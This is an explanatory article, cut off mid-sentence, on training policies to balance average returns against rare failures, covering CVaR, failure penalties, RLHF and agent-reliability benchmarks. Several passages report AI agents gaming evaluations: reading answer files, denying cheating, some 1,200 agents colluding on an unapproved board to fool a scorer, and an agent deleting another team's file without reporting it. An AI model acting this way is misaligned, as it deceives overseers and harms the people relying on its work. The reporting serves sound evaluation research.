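# Training policies to balance average performance against worst-case failures

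## What average and tail performance mean for a policy

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In most current systems, the rule is a neural network. A driving policy turns sensor readings into steering and braking; a language model is a policy that chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Most training methods adjust a policy to make its average score over many attempts as high as possible. A policy with a high average can still do very badly on rare attempts, which form the "tail" of the distribution of scores. Researchers in robotics, finance and machine learning have proposed other training objectives. Some keep the average but penalise failures or limit how often they happen. Others train only on the worst outcomes, or prepare the policy for unfavourable environments and for opponents who look for its weaknesses.

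### Policies, runs and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, with a numerical reward at each step. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a thermostat as an example. The policy reads the room temperature and switches the heater on or off, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target. One complete attempt from start to finish is a run (the literature also uses "episode", "trajectory" and "rollout"). The total reward from one run is its return:

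$$Z=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The examples below all use $\gamma=1$, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

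The same policy can earn very different returns on different runs. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a simulated car to turn left across traffic. A collision scored −50, an unfinished turn 0, and a finished turn between 10 and 60, with faster turns scoring higher. Each of the other cars randomly yielded, ignored the turning car or accelerated, so the same turn could earn 40 on one run and end in a crash on the next.

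A policy $\pi$ has a distribution of returns $Z$. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the mean of this distribution, the expected return $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[Z]$. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) treats the mean as just one summary of the distribution and mentions others that a user might want, such as the probability of a return below some threshold.

### Two policies, six measures

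Suppose two policies do the same job. Policy A scores 100 in 99% of runs and −500 in the other 1%. Policy B scores 90 every time. Which policy is better depends on which of six common measures is used.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (expected return) | 94 | 90 | A |
| Failure rate (return below 0) | 1% | 0% | B |
| 5% quantile (value at risk) | 100 | 90 | A |
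| 5% CVaR | −20 | 90 | B |
| Worst case | −500 | 90 | B |
| Regret, if A and B are the only options | 0 | 4 | A |

A's mean is $0.99\times100+0.01\times(-500)=94$. A method that maximises expected return will pick A, and A collects more over a long enough series of runs whose scores add up.

The failure rate is the probability $P(Z<c)$ that a run's return falls below a stated threshold $c$ for severe underperformance. Even if this rate is small, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of runs. If failures occur independently with probability $p$, that chance is $1-(1-p)^n$ over $n$ runs. For policy A, it is 63% over 100 runs, so someone who tests A 100 times before release has a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

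The failure rate doesn't measure how severe failures are. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, make this point about limits on the probability of exceeding a threshold, since making an outcome worse once it is past the threshold doesn't change that probability. A's −500 could become −500,000 and its failure rate would still be 1%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure both the probability of violations and their average severity for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Their safety score is one minus the product of the two. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging it in would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. But the score is itself a kind of mean. On their severity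 scale, an agent with minor violations (0.25) in 4% of tasks gets the same score as one with the gravest violations (1.0) in 1%, so distinguishing them requires looking at probability and severity separately.

The quantile, which finance calls value at risk or VaR, turns the question round: it fixes a fraction of runs and asks for the score at its upper edge. Formally,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\},$$

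the lowest score such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of runs come out at or below it. A's 5% quantile is 100, because only 1% of its runs score less than that. The quantile steps right over the failure. Majumdar and Pavone have a more extreme case, in costs, where lower is better. One controller costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At the 30% level the VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so a robot that minimised VaR would choose the second.

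Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. The fraction $\alpha$ is the risk level. *Return Capping* (2025) gives the general formula as an average of quantiles:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_x(Z)\,dx$$

A's worst 5% of runs consists of one percentage point at −500 and four at 100, so its 5% CVaR is $(0.01\times(-500)+0.04\times100)/0.05=-20$. Many papers print a shorter formula, $\mathbb{E}[Z\mid Z\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)]$, which is correct when returns vary continuously. For A it goes wrong: every run scores 100 or less, so the formula averages over all of them and returns 94. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, print the short version too, but for training they use a form that also works for discrete returns:

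$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

This formula takes a threshold $\eta$ and subtracts $1/\alpha$ times the average shortfall below it. The $\alpha$-quantile is the threshold that maximizes the result. With $\eta=100$, A's average shortfall is $0.01\times600=6$, so the result is $100-20\times6=-20$, as before.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that CVaR is also the ordinary mean after an adversary has reweighted the outcomes, where no outcome's probability may grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$ the factor is 20, so the adversary raises A's failure rate from 1% to 20%, and the mean drops to −20.

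Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) note in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that CVaR equals the mean at risk level $\alpha=1$ and approaches the worst case, the lowest possible return, as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0. For $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 1, A's CVaR is $100-6/\alpha$. It equals B's 90 at $\alpha=0.6$, so B has the higher CVaR at every risk level below 60%. The worst case does not depend on how likely it is. A's would be −500 even if the failure occurred once in a billion runs, and Majumdar and Pavone observe that a car whose only aim was never to crash would never leave the garage.

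Many training methods maximise a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, $(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{mean}+\lambda\cdot\text{CVaR}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A leads B by 4 points on the mean but trails by 110 on 5% CVaR, so even a small weight on the tail favours B, which scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds $4/114$, about 0.035.

Variance counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk, so it is a poor way to express the same concern, though it may look simpler. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller with a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, with one that has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first controller's cost is lower in one situation and equal in the rest. Yet its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with about 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimised this sum would choose the second.

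Regret compares a policy with what was possible. In an environment $e$ it is the shortfall of the policy's expected return from the best achievable there:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,e)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',e)-J(\pi,e)$$

If A and B are the only options, B's regret is 4 and A's is 0. In an environment where A fails 5% of the time, A's mean is 70, so A's regret is 20 and B's is 0. Learning theorists often use "regret" to mean the total shortfall a system accumulates over its runs while it is still learning. Wang and colleagues use it that way and measure the shortfall in CVaR.

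### Where a bad tail comes from

A 1% failure rate can arise in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One source of failures is chance within a run, which exposes every user to the same 1% risk on every attempt. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent a job for a day in a simulated organisation. The best agent, Astra 6.2, was run three times on a task in which a network broadcast displaces a local television show. It passed every check on one run. On the other two, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. It tried to take back one of the offers, but the message had already reached the advertiser. Penalising failures in the reward, optimising CVaR and capping the failure rate all act on this kind of variation, because they work on the distribution of returns over runs.

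A second source is variation among tasks or users. If A always scores 100 for 99 of every 100 users and always −500 for the other, the pooled distribution of returns and the A column of the table stay the same, but that one user bears every failure. Repeated runs can distinguish this variation from chance. The best agent in CoworkerBench solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% all three times. If every task had the same 68.2% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 97% at least once and 32% all three times in independent runs. The agent must therefore be dependable on some tasks and poor on others, with some results also varying by chance.

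Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, put the split into a formula. Let $\rho$ be an agent's true success probability on a task, $\tau^2$ the variance of $\rho$ across tasks, $M$ the number of tasks and $N$ the number of runs of each. The variance of the measured average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\Big(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\Big).$$

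In their illustration, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 80% of the time on the other quarter. The average is 35%, which matches neither task's success rate. Here $\tau^2$ is 0.0675 and the chance term is $0.16/N$, so repeating runs shrinks the chance term but doesn't change the difference between tasks. Agents with equal averages can also differ in spread. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares command-line agents with web-browser agents. The two were level on success rate, but with GPT-5.4 the command-line agent scored 45.5 on consistency across instances of the same type of task, against 15.2 for the browser agent. Distributionally robust optimisation over populations targets this source of variation by training for the group that fares worst. CVaR can also target it, if the worst fraction consists of tasks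 or users instead of single runs.

The designer may also be wrong about the environment. If A's 1% comes from a simulator and the true rate is 2%, A's mean is 88, below B's. The break-even rate is one in sixty, about 1.7%, so an error of less than a factor of two reverses the ranking by the mean. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates this uncertainty from chance. Averaging over chance in a fixed environment gives a single expected return, while uncertainty about which environment is the real one gives a distribution of expected returns. More runs in the wrong simulator make the estimate more precise but don't correct its error. Two objectives address this uncertainty. One maximizes performance in the worst environment within a stated range, called an ambiguity set, and the other minimizes the maximum regret over that range. CVaR gives partial protection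 because it reweights outcomes, but an outcome with zero probability in the simulator still has zero probability after the adversary multiplies it by twenty.

Lastly, an opponent may deliberately look for the input that triggers A's failure. Anyone who finds it can make A score −500 on every run they choose, so A's 1% failure rate in ordinary use does not indicate the risk. Adversarial training is designed for this case. It searches for inputs or environments that make the policy fail and includes them in training. Most reliability figures do not cover such attacks. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small gains in reliability despite large gains in accuracy, but they tested only natural variation and accidental faults.

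### The policy-gradient step

Most of the methods in later sections modify one basic training step. A policy network has adjustable weights $\theta$, and the policy gradient is the direction in which to change them so that the expected return rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[Z\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

$\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents REINFORCE, an early algorithm that runs the current policy, records the actions and the return, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that actions from high-return runs become more likely and those from low-return runs less likely. Trainers usually subtract a baseline from the return, such as the batch average, to make the gradient estimate less noisy. If a batch of 100 runs of policy A contains exactly one failure, the average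 return is 94, so each success has a weight of +6 and the failure has a weight of −594, equal in size to the weights of all 99 successes combined. If the batch contains no failure, every weight is zero and the policy does not change. Objectives that protect the tail change these weights. A CVaR version, for example, computes its update from only the worst runs.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

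Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same step to language models. Lambert describes three stages. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and policy-gradient steps raise the score. A run is one prompt $x$ with one complete answer $y$, and the whole answer usually counts as a single action. The objective is

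$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from that starting point, and a larger $\beta$ holds it closer. The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect, and hard optimisation tends to find answers that it overrates, a problem known as reward hacking; *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent models leave the penalty out.

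Both terms of this objective are averages, so the problem with policy A also arises in RLHF. Liu and colleagues point out that even when developers limit expected harmfulness, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. If training raises the share of harmful answers to a prompt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and otherwise keeps the mix the same, the KL term grows by only about 0.04, which lowers the objective by about 0.004 at $\beta=0.1$. Liu and colleagues therefore apply CVaR to the score of each answer after subtracting its share of the penalty, $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which takes the place of the return $Z$. This tail still depends on the reward model's scores, so it will not include a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly.

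## The case for maximising the average and pricing failures into the reward

One way to deal with policy A is to keep the average as the objective and ask whether −500 was the right score for a failure. If a failure really scores −2,000, A's mean is $0.99\times100-0.01\times2000=79$, and maximising expected return leads to policy B with no special treatment of the tail. The two policies have equal means when a failure scores −900. On this view, someone who still prefers B when a failure scores −500 must think the score understates the harm, and should correct it.

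The reasoning comes from expected-utility theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the average of some numerical utility. If a run without failure is worth $G$, and a failure with probability $p$ costs $c$ relative to that, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]=G-p\cdot c.$$

For A, failures subtract an average of $p\cdot c = 0.01\times600 = 6$ points per run, and its mean of 94 already includes that deduction. Utility need not be proportional to money. If losing $1,000 would hurt a small firm more than ten times as much as losing $100, the designer can make the penalty for the larger loss more than ten times as large, and the objective is still an average.

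A separate weight on the tail would then count the same harm twice. Suppose a trainer puts a weight of 0.1 on 5% CVaR and 0.9 on the mean. A's failure happens in 1% of all runs but makes up 20% of the worst 5%, so the mixture treats it as if it happened in $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times20\%=2.9\%$ of runs. If the reward of −500 already covered all the harm, the failure now gets almost three times the weight it should.

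CVaR also breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, independence, which requires that mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options not change which is better. If a power cut ends 10% of runs at −1,000 whichever policy is in charge, the worst 5% of runs are all power cuts. A and B then both have a 5% CVaR of −1,000, so the objective no longer distinguishes them, although their means still differ by 3.6 points. How much this matters depends on whether rationality requires independence. In 1953 Maurice Allais described choices that violate it and that many people make, and some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, defend such choices as rational.

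A second argument relies only on repetition. A's return has a standard deviation of about 60 points per run. After 100 independent runs, B is ahead 26% of the time, because two failures are enough to erase A's lead. After 10,000 runs, A's expected lead is 40,000 points, almost seven standard deviations of the total, and B is almost never ahead. An operator who runs a policy millions of times gets an average return very close to the mean.

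Finally, a more capable policy should fail less. A car that predicts other drivers better finishes its turns faster and crashes less. Training on the average improves both, and it uses every run instead of only the worst few.

### Failures that come together

The argument from repetition needs independent runs and a finite variance, which Milletarì and Kundu also assume when they average agents' success rates. If any two runs have correlation $r$, the variance of the average return over $n$ runs is

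$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Z)=\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1-r}{n}+r\Big),$$

and the second term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. With A's 60 points and $r=0.1$, the standard deviation of the average never drops below 19 points, which swamps A's lead of 4.

Copies of one model share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail tends to make the others fail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so engineers cannot just multiply the agents' reliabilities. If an agent and its checker each miss 1% of problems independently, both miss one in 10,000, but if they miss the same 1%, the checker catches none of the agent's errors.

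Agents can also affect each other directly, in which case their runs are not independent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

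If the harms from separate failures simply add, correlation between failures leaves the expected total unchanged, and a strict expected-utility maximiser can accept it. But harms often don't simply add. A thousand failures in the same hour may be far worse than a thousand spread over a year, since nobody has the staff to repair them all at once. The harm from one failure then depends on how many other copies are failing, which a reward computed one run at a time can't account for.

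### Setting the price

Designers can easily set the penalty for an irreversible failure too low. Suppose a deployment is planned to last 1,000 runs, but A's first failure ends it. A collects about 9,400 points in total, while B collects 90,000. The penalty of 600 didn't account for the runs lost after the failure. A designer can fix this by calculating the return over the whole deployment, but then 1,000 runs yield only one training example.

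Other failures need a judgement of severity, and the choice of scale matters a lot. Rabanser and colleagues have a language model rate each of an agent's errors from 0 to 10, then convert the ratings into weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Destructive operations and data loss get the top weight and a recoverable wrong output gets the lowest, so a deleted database counts only four times as much as a minor slip. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page from the same project, gives a worked example of $p\cdot c$. GPT-5.2 had a violation rate of 5.1% and an average severity of 0.625, which multiply to 0.032, for a safety score of 0.968. Real harms probably span a much wider range than four to one. Of 3,607 unverified user reports in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a language model classed 3.4% as irreversible or critical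 and 41% as doing no real damage.

A penalty also has no effect on a failure that the grader misses. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating. In the other passes, they looked up published solutions or read the answer from the evaluation's files. A pass-rate reward would have counted these failures, more than a third of the passes, as successes.

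Larger penalties can make up for imperfect detection, up to a point. Suppose an honest attempt passes 26% of the time, a pass is worth 100, and cheating always passes unless the grader catches it. If the grader catches 10% of cheats, the penalty must exceed 640 for cheating to score worse on average than honest work. At 1% it must exceed 7,300, and at zero no penalty is large enough. Kouremetis also warned the models in the prompt that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating and four cheated more than before. A warning at test time is weak evidence about what a penalty in training would do.

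Asking the model is not a reliable way to detect failures either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, for which the UK's AI Security Institute monitored cyber evaluations, found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating at all. Some failures may also never appear during grading, because a policy can come close to the best possible average in training while pursuing a wrong goal.

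### Rare failures in a training batch

Even if the reward is right and the grader misses nothing, training still has to encounter the failure. If the failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run and a batch contains 1,000 runs, it appears about once in 100 batches. There is a 37% chance that 100 batches contain no failure, and a trainer needs about 300 batches for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

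The policy gradient is still correct on average, but it varies greatly from batch to batch. Suppose every success scores 100 points and a failure subtracts a million, which lowers the average score by 10 points per run. About 99 batches out of 100 contain no failure and leave the policy unchanged. In the remaining batch, the failure has a weight of −999,000 and each success +1,000, so the whole correction comes in one very large step based on a single example.

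Many trainers prevent such steps by dividing the weights by the standard deviation of returns in the batch, but this can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. With one failure among 1,000 otherwise equal runs, the failure's weight is −31.6 whether the penalty is 600 or a million. When the successful runs vary in score, the penalty's size still has some effect, but the effect shrinks as the failure accounts for more of the standard deviation. A penalty of a million could therefore produce almost the same training as a penalty of a thousand.

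Someone who wants to keep the average as the objective can drop this normalisation, or sample dangerous situations more often and scale their weights down to match. If dangerous situations come up 1,000 times as often in training and each counts for a thousandth as much, the mean is unchanged and the failure shows up about ten times per batch. Sampling this way works only if the designer knows which situations are dangerous.

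Heavy-tailed costs are even harder to price. Suppose the cost of a failure exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-a}$, for $x\ge1$. With $a=1.1$, the expected cost is 11, and the worst 0.1% of failures account for 53% of it. A sample of 1,000 failures has a 37% chance of including none of these, and its average is then about 5. Halving the typical error of the average takes about 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much when the variance is finite. If $a$ is 1 or less, the expected cost is infinite and $p\cdot c$ gives no usable price. CVaR has the same problem, because it averages the same extreme costs and gives them more weight.

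### Whether more capable agents fail less

*Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) offers a simple model that supports the claim that capability reduces failures, and suggests by how much. The model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, which fits results on a set of research-engineering tasks. An agent with half-life $h$ then succeeds on a task of human length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$. Doubling the half-life roughly halves the failure rate on any short task. But an agent with a half-life of ten hours reaches 99% success only on tasks of under nine minutes, and 99.999% only on tasks of about half a second. Reducing failures from 1% to 0.001% on the same task requires a half-life about a thousand times as long. We don't know whether the model holds for other kinds of task, and most of these failures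 are merely unfinished work.

Rabanser and colleagues studied reliability more broadly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in spring 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer-service worker who can issue refunds and change bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Agents attempted each task five times. They were also tested with reworded instructions, changed data formats and a 20% chance of a fault at each tool call. After the tasks, the agents rated their own confidence, and a language model checked the transcripts for violations. The team used these results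 to compute twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions and same resource use across runs | Outcomes vary in all models; the mix of actions is steadier than their order |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept under tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Near the ceiling for faults and formats; large differences for rewording |
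| Predictability | Calibration (80% confidence means 80% success), discrimination (higher confidence on tasks that succeed), and the Brier score, which combines them | Calibration improved; discrimination on GAIA did not |
| Safety | Share of tasks without violations, and severity of violations | Far fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three groups, with the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a post by causaLens, which sells agent software, gives figures from an earlier preprint that covered 14 models. On GAIA, accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues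 have since corrected a mistake in how they calculated outcome consistency, so the sevenfold gap is only a rough guide.

The team keeps safety out of the overall score so that averaging can't hide rare catastrophes, and imposes a hard constraint that safety must not get worse. This differs from penalising failures in the reward, because no gain in consistency can make up for more violations.

These results weaken the case for maximising the average less than they first appear to. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. Outcome consistency, for instance, is the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the success rate on a task, so an agent that fails a task all five times scores a perfect 1 on it. Agents did fail fewer tasks as accuracy rose, but their consistency and their ability to tell which tasks they would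 fail improved little. The violation rate, which is the closest of the twelve metrics to a rate of severe failures, fell markedly, and the most capable model from each provider had the best compliance. The evidence on both sides is limited because the study used one agent design per benchmark, a language model to judge safety, and a temperature of zero, which may overstate consistency because the model could choose its most likely token every time.

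Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that enough capability would make reliability a non-issue. They accept this for an agent with 100% accuracy, which is trivially consistent, but current agents are far from that. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999%. They acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach full reliability in three years, but they don't believe progress will be linear, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

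Newer models have not settled the question. In November 2026, Milletarì and Kundu wrote that even the strongest models struggle to perform consistently on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. However, some of the latest models do very well at avoiding cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and filed no report. The rates below come from the tracker and from Faisal's article about it.

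| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Later models from the same developer tend to cheat less, which fits the idea that capability helps. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheats less than Opus 5. But developers also train against cheating, and the tracker's data don't separate the two effects. The cheating rates of the two Gemini 4 models differ by more than a factor of two, although their reports are only six days apart. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. How the models rank also depends on the type of failure. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in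 which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

AISI found attempted cheating in every model it tested and no clear trend with capability. It concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. It also warned that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. If a model cheats a tenth as often but does twenty times the damage each time, $p\cdot c$ doubles.

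If training can reduce cheating this much, penalising failures in the reward may be enough while failures are common. A batch of 1,000 runs would contain about 628 examples of cheating to learn from at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, but only eight at GPT-6.2 Astra's. The better the training works, the fewer examples the next batch will contain.

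## The case for optimising the worst fraction of outcomes

Penalising failures within the average reward protects against them only if the penalties are roughly the right size. Another approach leaves the reward alone and changes which runs count. The trainer maximises the 5% CVaR, the average return over the worst 5% of runs, and ignores the other 95%. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, showed how to do this with policy gradients. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connected CVaR with robustness, since it equals the mean return after an adversary has reweighted the outcomes within limits. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the approach important for high-stakes uses such as driving, robotic surgery and finance, and they fixed two faults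 in the original algorithm.

CVaR can select the safer policy even when the designer underestimates the harm of a failure. Policy B has a higher mean than policy A only if a failure scores below −900, but it has a higher 5% CVaR whenever a failure scores below 50. A designer who scores a failure at −500 when the true harm is closer to −2,000 would therefore still choose B under CVaR. This partly answers the objection that weighting the tail counts the same harm twice, since it does so only if the reward already covers all of the harm. If −500 was right, choosing B lowers the average score by 4 points per run.

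### Why CVaR displaced earlier measures of risk

Researchers had tried other ways to make policies cautious. One was exponential utility, which scores a policy by

$$U_\kappa(Z)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\kappa Z}\big].$$

The exponential makes low returns count for much more than high ones, and a larger $\kappa$ means more caution. But $\kappa$ is hard to choose. Policy A scores 92 at $\kappa=0.001$, −61 at 0.01 and −454 at 0.1, while B scores 90 throughout, so A ranks above B only when $\kappa$ is below about 0.0016. A designer cannot tell from the task which of these values is reasonable, and the answer depends on the units of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, $\kappa$ must be divided by ten to give the same ranking. A risk level of 5%, by contrast, means the worst one in twenty runs whatever the units.

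The other forerunner was mean-variance, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. As Majumdar and Pavone's pair of controllers showed, it can give a higher score to a policy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, wrote that CVaR addresses some of the shortcomings of variance-based measures and had become popular in finance and operations research because it can be computed efficiently. CVaR is also a coherent measure of risk, and *Return Capping* points out that mean-variance and VaR are not. Under a coherent measure, the worse controller cannot score higher, and the risk of two positions held together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. VaR violates the second requirement.

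### The CVaR policy gradient

The gradient comes from the threshold formula for CVaR, which is the maximum over thresholds $\eta$ of $\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(\eta-Z,0)]$. For policy A at $\alpha=0.05$, the best threshold is 100, which gives −20. A threshold of 90 gives −28, and 110 gives −210.

A small change in the network's weights $\theta$ affects this maximum in two ways. It changes the distribution of returns, and it moves the best threshold, $q_\alpha$. But the curve is flat at its maximum, so a small movement of the threshold makes no difference, and the trainer can treat $q_\alpha$ as fixed. What remains is $-1/\alpha$ times the expected shortfall below $q_\alpha$. This is an ordinary average, so the usual policy-gradient formula applies, with the negative shortfall in place of the return:

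$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{Z\le q_\alpha\}\,(Z-q_\alpha)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{Z\le q_\alpha\}$ is 1 for runs in the tail and 0 for the rest. In practice, the trainer collects $N$ runs, estimates $q_\alpha$ as the $\alpha$-quantile of their returns, and averages over the batch.

In a batch of 100 runs of policy A with one failure, the estimated 5% quantile is 100, so the failure falls short by 600 and its weight in the update is $-600/(0.05\times100)=-120$. Under the mean, its weight would be $-594/100$, or about −6. CVaR therefore gives the failure about twenty times as much weight, the same factor of $1/\alpha$ that the adversary may apply. The 99 successes have a weight of zero, and no run can have a positive weight. The update only makes the actions in bad runs less likely,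 and other actions gain probability because the total must be one.

### Discarded runs and blindness to success

The first practical fault is wasted data. At a risk level of $\alpha = 5\%$, the trainer must collect 100 runs for every 5 that contribute to the update. Greenberg and colleagues estimate that this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of $1/\alpha$ compared with training on the mean.

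The second fault can stop learning completely. Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to a limit of 32. The shortest route passes through a zone that has a guard in 20% of runs. A guard takes away a random number of points, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. The average loss from crossing the zone is therefore 6.4 points, small enough to make the shortcut worthwhile on average, but the loss averages about 76 points in the worst 5% of crossings. A longer route avoids the guard and has the higher 5% CVaR.

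An untrained policy mostly wanders. As many as 90% of early runs reach neither the target nor the guard, and they all get the same low score. The worst 5% of a batch then all have this score, which is also the quantile, so $Z-q_\alpha$ is zero for each of them. Runs that found the long route score above the quantile, so the indicator removes them. Every weight in the batch is therefore zero, and the policy doesn't change. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* calls this "blindness to success".

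They also prove that luck is very unlikely to end it. If a fraction $\beta$ of a policy's returns tie at the bottom, with $\beta>\alpha$, the probability of escaping at any point in the next $n$ updates is at most

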